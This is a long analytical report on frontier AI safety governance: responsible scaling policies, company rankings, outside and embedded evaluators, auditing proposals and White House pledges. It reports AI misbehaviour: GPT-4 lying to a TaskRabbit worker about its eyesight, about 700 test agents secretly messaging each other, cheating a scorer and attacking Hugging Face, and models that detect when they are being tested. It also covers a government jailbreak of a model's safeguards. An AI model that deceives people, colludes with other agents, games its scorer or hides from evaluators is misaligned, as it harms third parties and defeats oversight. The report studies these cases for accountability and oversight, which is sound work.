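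Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents its central argument as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of what its rivals did, such as keeping its level 3 protections, from stronger measures it recommended for the whole industry.

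### What the new policy promises

Version 3.0 replaced the general promise to halt with narrower promises that depend on competitors. The new promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams.

| Anthropic's position | Competitors' safeguards | Promise to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | Any | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
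| Not clearly ahead | Strong at every relevant competitor | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| Not clearly ahead | Weak or unknown at one or more | None, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that most worries supporters of a pause. Promises become fragile when each depends on all the others. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping a costly safeguard. If their promises are unconditional, four of them will keep it on average. If every promise lapses as soon as one company breaks its own, the chance that all five remain bound is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

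Conditional promises can also help, because they assure a cautious competitor that Anthropic will not exploit that caution. But this works only if companies can see each other's safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic added two forms of transparency. In risk reports, due every three to six months, it explains the overall danger from its models and its reasons for continuing, and outsiders review some of these reports. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it lists goals that it grades in public but does not treat as binding. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had met one goal nearly three months early by building an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards and comparing it with the efforts of outsiders who were paid rewards.

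### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics had doubted these policies from the beginning. A LessWrong index page, *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), lists posts titled "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". Siméon Campos, who wrote the second, later co-wrote the SaferAI study that gave the policies low scores.

In 2026 the main complaint was that Anthropic had broken a promise. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, had helped METR word its original proposal. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to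 similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got a different impression.

The earlier documents partly support Karnofsky. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a developer to continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk. METR's condition was that the developer tell its staff, board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. This clause, which few readers noticed, had made the promise much weaker by October 2024.

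Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave a mixed assessment. They disliked the change at first because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that breaking a clear promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They also thought an actual pause would have given governments a credible warning, while a report that admits high risk and defends the release anyway is easier to ignore.

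They became more positive after studying the policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The old rules had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They valued the risk reports particularly because they cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

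Even so, Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own. For instance, it could have set a minimum budget for its safety goals or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither step would have put it far behind a competitor. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. These objections are hard for Anthropic to answer, because its case against acting alone applies mainly to safeguards that are very expensive or slow to build.

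The central disagreement is about what a pause by one company would achieve. Anthropic's argument would be strong if competitors took its customers and staff, but keeping the promise would have been worth the risk if a pause persuaded governments to restrain all developers. No frontier developer has halted training long enough to show which outcome is more likely.

Anthropic has since delayed a release, though no binding promise required it to. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks to develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if progress was unsatisfactory in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in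 general release, which is a smaller sacrifice than a halt in training. The announcement came during growing criticism from the AI safety community, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently did not see a short delay as a serious commercial setback.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other companies besides Anthropic also retreated. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's updated policy lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that its leaders can override its internal safety advisory group. They judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backed away from its own. These findings are interpretations of public documents, and the reviewers describe the changes at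 Google DeepMind and Meta only briefly.

Some of the weakening came before version 3.0. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors and that some had loosened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. Other developers therefore cannot all have been following Anthropic's example of February 2026. More likely, they faced the same competition. Four of the six companies whose policies had contained the whole mechanism had now weakened the part that could stop their work.

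The institute found that over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published longer and more detailed frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks often lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits. Regulation seems to have led companies to document safety better, even as competition led them to weaken their promises to halt.

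### Ranking companies to create peer pressure

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year so that anyone can compare the companies. For the July 2026 edition, its staff used public documents, news reports and a survey to collect evidence on nine developers under 37 headings. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each heading, and the institute averaged their grades.

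Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+, the same as in the previous edition. It also had the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−, even though the reviewers criticised it for dropping the promise to halt. A company can weaken an important commitment and still lead the ranking if its rivals do no better.

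Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 headings is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company completed the institute's own survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who let customers download and adapt their models. These objections matter more for the exact grades than for the finding about pause commitments, which anyone can check by comparing versions of the policies.

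Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and has an interest in the index's success, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Five of the nine completed it, up from very few at the beginning. That is some evidence that companies care about the ranking, but filling in a survey is much easier than changing a safeguard. For the first time, xAI declined to take part, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

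The nuclear industry's ratings had more force because they were based on inspections and could cost a utility money. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it can penalize companies only by embarrassing them. Its ranking probably works best on companies that already want a reputation for safety, and some of the companies with the lowest grades don't.

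## Outside testing of frontier models and the question of who is trusted to do it

The Future of Life Institute grades companies largely on what they publish about themselves. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety claims, can check some of those statements directly, but only if the company gives them access. American nuclear operators' insurer required them to accept inspection, and their regulator could close their plants. AI companies, by contrast, choose most of their evaluators, decide what those evaluators may see, and have often had a say in what the evaluators publish.

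Few people can find a hidden fault in a frontier model, and many of them have worked at a frontier developer or know people who work at one. These ties help evaluators get access, but they also give outsiders a reason to doubt the results.

### Tests around a model's release

METR, the nonprofit that first proposed frontier safety policies, began testing models when it was still called ARC Evals. OpenAI gave it several early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could acquire money and computing power, copy itself and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective at these tasks. In one exercise, GPT-4 got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

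OpenAI reported the results of ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. The card disclosed that ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never tested the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. ARC Evals published its own account, listed on METR's website, on 17 March, three days after the release. It was then working with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought it might one day certify companies that met voluntary safety standards.

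Outside testing sometimes came after release. In 2024 METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, tested GPT-4o after OpenAI had released its text version, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-4o system card*. For the o3 model a year later, OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and candidates for the final version, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). METR also began to draw broader conclusions. Its *Progress Report* (2025) calls its assessment of GPT-5 a big step forward because it covered whether that model, or others soon to follow, could cause a catastrophic loss of control.

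Evaluators still had little time. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and did not consider its results substantial evidence either way. Apollo received one early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, according to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo could not properly judge the model's alignment because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

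Government testers have had similar trouble. The American and British institutes work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains. In April 2026 the British AI Security Institute got past GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

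Giving outside evaluators more time would help only up to a point. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, and an evaluator runs 1,000 tests. The chance that the evaluator never sees the behaviour is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 per cent. A company that runs the same model on a million internal tasks should expect about 100 cases, so its own records are far more informative than a short outside test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by sending questions to a model.

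### Reviews of the companies' own assessments

Evaluators can also review a developer's methods and reasoning instead of repeating its tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists such reviews among the kinds of outside assessment the company has used since GPT-4.

An early example is the outside review of gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Because a malicious user could retrain such a model, OpenAI tried to make one as dangerous as possible itself, then measured its abilities in biology and hacking. It asked METR and other outside experts to criticise the method. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. OpenAI added fine-tuning experiments on correcting laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated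 virology test and stated its assumptions about poorly funded attackers more clearly. METR published a summary of its own advice and OpenAI's follow-up that October.

This is fairly good evidence that outside criticism changed a company's work. The changes OpenAI described improved the tests and the write-up, which is much less demanding than withholding a model. The figures also cover all the reviewers, so they don't show how much of METR's advice OpenAI took.

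METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more regularly. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it published five reviews, two on the risk of sabotage by Claude, two on automated research and one on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) set out the terms of the misalignment review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to its comments. But readers would probably not have learned of a vetoed review, so the published ones cannot show how a company treats its harshest critics.

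### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried to reduce this control in a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed each company as a whole and was not tied to a model release. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

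METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential facts METR could make public. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent all four a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made small edits in response to their comments. This made METR more independent than it had been under some earlier agreements, which required it to submit its reports for approval.

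Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without public notice, so readers cannot rule out that a fifth company joined, disliked its private report and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise confidential facts, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledged that it had accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with companies. This affected the design of the study and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist a redaction. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stood by its conclusions, but an evaluator that avoids comparisons gives up one of the strongest means of peer pressure. Nuclear inspectors used such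 comparisons every year when they showed chief executives one another's scores.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible to solve. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and many began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

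On 28 July METR published its view of what outsiders need to investigate such incidents. It wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators arrived at OpenAI the next evening.

OpenAI invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR, for a two-day visit. After they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and findings. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.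 They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

OpenAI also set the dates and questions the investigation would cover. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. It could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators included more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

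In a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Any successor will face the same difficulty. They stood by their findings and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, however, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes.

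### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies offered much deeper access after the incident. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with access like that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. This became known as embedded assessment because evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months.

Outside researchers quickly published advice on how to do embedded evaluation well. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, released on 21 September, recommended that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear route for raising serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that each developer make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute, and warned that the programme might achieve little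 if the findings did not affect development decisions. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI published seven principles of its own, including time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

METR added its own proposals in October. One, on its website, has a title that gives its aim as "better informing the public about loss-of-control risks from frontier AI development". This aim matters for the design because a company could learn a great deal from an embedded evaluator whose findings never became public. Another proposal, for assessing how a company monitors its models, became the basis of a preliminary agreement with OpenAI.

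Anthropic was the first of the two companies to announce an embedded team. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord pledging companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), puts the team at six people. They have company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access to tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Five days later, METR released a review it had agreed to write under the old terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication.

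OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
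| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, as well as selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing, equipment and workspace.

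Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so bad findings reach people with power, which is one of the conditions that made nuclear inspections effective. Transluce is not allowed to publish the pilot's results about unreleased models, where dangerous behaviour may first appear.

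Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions limit its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

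These terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it did not fulfil the pledge.

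### Ties between evaluators and companies

By September 2026 some White House officials and AI executives thought the established evaluators were too close to the leading companies. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to the effective altruism movement. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

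METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano, the investigator's husband, joined the board after the investigation had ended. Both points matter, but they answer only part of the criticism, because METR began inside a research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Curi describes the ties without identifying any finding that they distorted, so the criticism gives readers a reason for caution but does not show that METR was biased.

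METR's finances support its claim to independence from the companies it assesses. In late 2025 it told donors that each of its three main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That lets it refuse payment from the companies, although it still accepts free use of their models. But many donors to AI safety research have ties to effective altruism, so refusing company money does little to satisfy critics of that movement.

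Evaluators' dependence on access is harder to avoid. A company can end an assessment without giving a reason, and an evaluator without access can report little that the public could not find out alone. METR's own statements about redactions and unflattering claims are better evidence of this pressure than anything its critics have produced. METR deserves some credit for publishing them, since hiding such compromises would have made it look more independent.

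Goodfire's involvement raises a more ordinary commercial concern. The company sells tools for analysing the inside of AI models, and its work in the pilot is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Work of this kind may well make training safer, but it gives the public less reason for confidence than an assessment written for outsiders.

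Defenders of the current evaluators reply that AI research has always been a small field and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to the work, because they know which records to ask for and can tell when an explanation doesn't make sense. METR, for example, recently hired an economist who had been a data scientist at OpenAI. Nuclear inspectors also came from the industry they inspected, but they had the backing of a regulator.

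The alternatives have weaknesses too. Consultancies and defence contractors have fewer ties to the AI safety community, but their staff may know less about how a model could deceive its testers. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would require competitors to share their most valuable secrets. Government institutes have more public authority, but the British institute could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Axios that the companies' efforts were good but rested only on goodwill, which he did not think was enough.

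Companies also need to trust evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had set up cyber tests in ways that let its models act beyond the intended boundaries. Incidents like these give a company a legitimate reason to keep testers on its own premises and equipment, but it can also use them as an excuse to restrict access more than security requires.

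### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

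The dispute bears directly on outside testing. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

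Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company may have good reason to punish someone who discloses secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell METR, whichever account is right. Evaluators rely on such conversations to learn which questions to ask. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx told NPR. OpenAI's November rules give staff an official way to talk to some evaluators, which may protect those who use it. But the rules also require approval for other conversations, which makes it harder for an employee to raise a concern that managers would rather keep private.

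### Audit levels, insurers and buyers

A more ambitious proposal would require auditors to be independent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors use confidential information to check both a developer's safety claims and its practices. They compare this to financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines private records and publishes a conclusion that investors can use. Their many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the work well but whose organisations could gain from more demand for it.

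The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | How much the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly examines particular systems | The best existing practice, and a suggested baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
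| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The embedded assessments of late 2026 move towards the second level, although those at OpenAI cover only selected areas of the company. Even the second level would not fully protect readers from a company that tried to deceive its auditors. An auditor who chooses which records to inspect can make deception harder, but can still miss records that nobody mentions.

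Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call urgently for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and for a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Some of these ideas have reached OpenAI, whose published protocols include sections on conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

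Safety alone may not persuade a company to accept such an audit, so the proposal relies on people who already have power over its business. An insurer that would have to pay for an AI accident has a reason to find out how likely one is. Suppose it would charge a developer $10 million a year without an audit and $7 million with a good audit result. An audit costing $2 million would then save the developer a net $1 million. Insurers of nuclear plants used inspectors' ratings in much the same way.

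This works only if the insurance policy clearly covers harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude such harm, and to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit coverage. They also want government buyers to require audits, with the strictest rules in fields such as health and defence. A large customer can insist on an audit before signing a contract, without waiting for a law.

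Insurance is probably better suited to ordinary accidents than to catastrophes. Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any policy would pay, so the premium would not reflect the full danger. Buyers of AI models also focus on ordinary failures. A hospital cares much more about whether a model gives its doctors reliable advice than about whether the developer could lose control of a different model in training.

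Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An auditor's verdict would therefore depend on private judgement. She would prefer the evidence to be public so that researchers could argue about it and develop better standards.

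Brundage and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential, and that most readers could not interpret them anyway. But their comparison with accounting is a poor answer to the strongest part of Cotra's criticism. Accountants agree on what sound accounts look like, so a second firm can check the first one's work against the same rules, whereas two equally honest AI evaluators could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model is safe. Publishing more of the evidence would let people who distrust METR or OpenAI judge the reasoning for themselves.

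## White House safety pledges of 2023 and 2026

Leading AI companies have twice promised the White House that outsiders would check their safety work, first in 2023 under Joe Biden and again in 2026 under Donald Trump. Both pledges include practices that people outside the companies had already recommended, and neither sets a penalty for breaking it. Officials can propose an idea to every major developer at once, which researchers cannot do through a fellowship or a paper.

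### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the first pledge in July 2023. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

1. Test models for dangerous abilities and harm to society, using both staff and outsiders (a practice known as red-teaming).
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to defeat safeguards, with other companies and governments.
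3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by insiders.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards.
5. Develop ways to show that AI produced a recording or an image.
6. Publish what models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as detecting cancer early.

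O'Brien and Miller reported in July 2023 that the pledge called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not strictly apply to GPT-4 or Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

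### Where the commitments came from

The first commitment probably owes something to ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR. The White House's list of risks to test for included a model's ability to copy itself. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for that ability, and OpenAI had published the results four months before the pledge. The dates are consistent with the item coming from outside the AI companies, but OpenAI knew about the test and could have suggested it to officials itself.

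The practice of rewarding people who report flaws came from computer security, where in 1995 Netscape began paying people who found bugs in its browser. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, recommended that AI developers try similar rewards for reports of bias and safety problems. Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time, but many of the co-authors came from universities and nonprofits.

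The fifth commitment depended more on industry. Many of the companies that produce images or audio follow a technical standard from a coalition that several of them help lead. The commitment left out text, although academics had recently proposed ways to watermark it.

According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, Biden and the vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, before the pledges, and Biden met outside experts and researchers in San Francisco in June. The companies therefore had a chance to shape the promises before signing them.

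### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, made the most thorough check of the pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only information the companies had published by 31 December 2024.

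For example, the seventh commitment includes a promise to empower "trust and safety" teams, which deal with the misuse of a company's products. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for this item, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole group discussed any disagreement.

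The average score was 53 per cent.

| Joined | Scores (per cent) | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

(The paper prints 36.7 per cent for Adobe, but only 50 per cent fits the averages it reports.)

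The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. The next weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

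Some of the high scores mean little. The average for marking audio and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies got the full score because they made no models that generate audio or images. Among the eight that did, the average was about 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had a commercial reason to do anyway.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, and a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the sixth commitment, the companies had not promised to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well but not say how, since a detailed description could help thieves. However, at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

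Scoring many of the indicators also required judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 76 per cent. They would have agreed about half the time if both had awarded points at random at the average rate, so small differences between companies deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

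An earlier review found a similar range of results. In October 2023 the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier developers, and six companies released safety policies the same day at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave the policies scores from 48 per cent (Meta) to 82 per cent (Anthropic). All six met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected was too broad. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments.

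Neither review shows that a pledge changed what a company did. A company could have earned many of its points through work it had already planned. To measure a pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they have changed within about six months.

### Early and late signatories

Research on other voluntary programmes predicts that late joiners will do less, since they can benefit from the reputation that earlier members earned. The averages of 69, 45 and 13 per cent fit this prediction. Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group scored higher merely because it had more time to publish documents, since the first two groups both had more than 15 months, although Apple had only five.

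But the date of joining may not explain the difference in scores. Six of the seven companies in the first group belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, by the end of 2024, and these six had the highest scores of all. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the average for the second group. Inflection was an unusual case, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024, but its score still suggests that being a large frontier developer mattered more than signing early.

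Large developers have more staff to write safety documents, and the commitments suited their business better. A promise to protect model weights, for example, means little to a company that mostly builds products on other firms' models. The White House had also been meeting the heads of four of the companies since May, so companies may have signed early as much because of the government's attention as their own enthusiasm.

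### Legal protection for people who find flaws

The fourth commitment adopts an outside idea without giving outsiders what they need to use it. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon has to ask it repeatedly to break its rules. Companies' terms of service often forbid this, and a company could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Some researchers may therefore avoid such tests or keep quiet about what they find.

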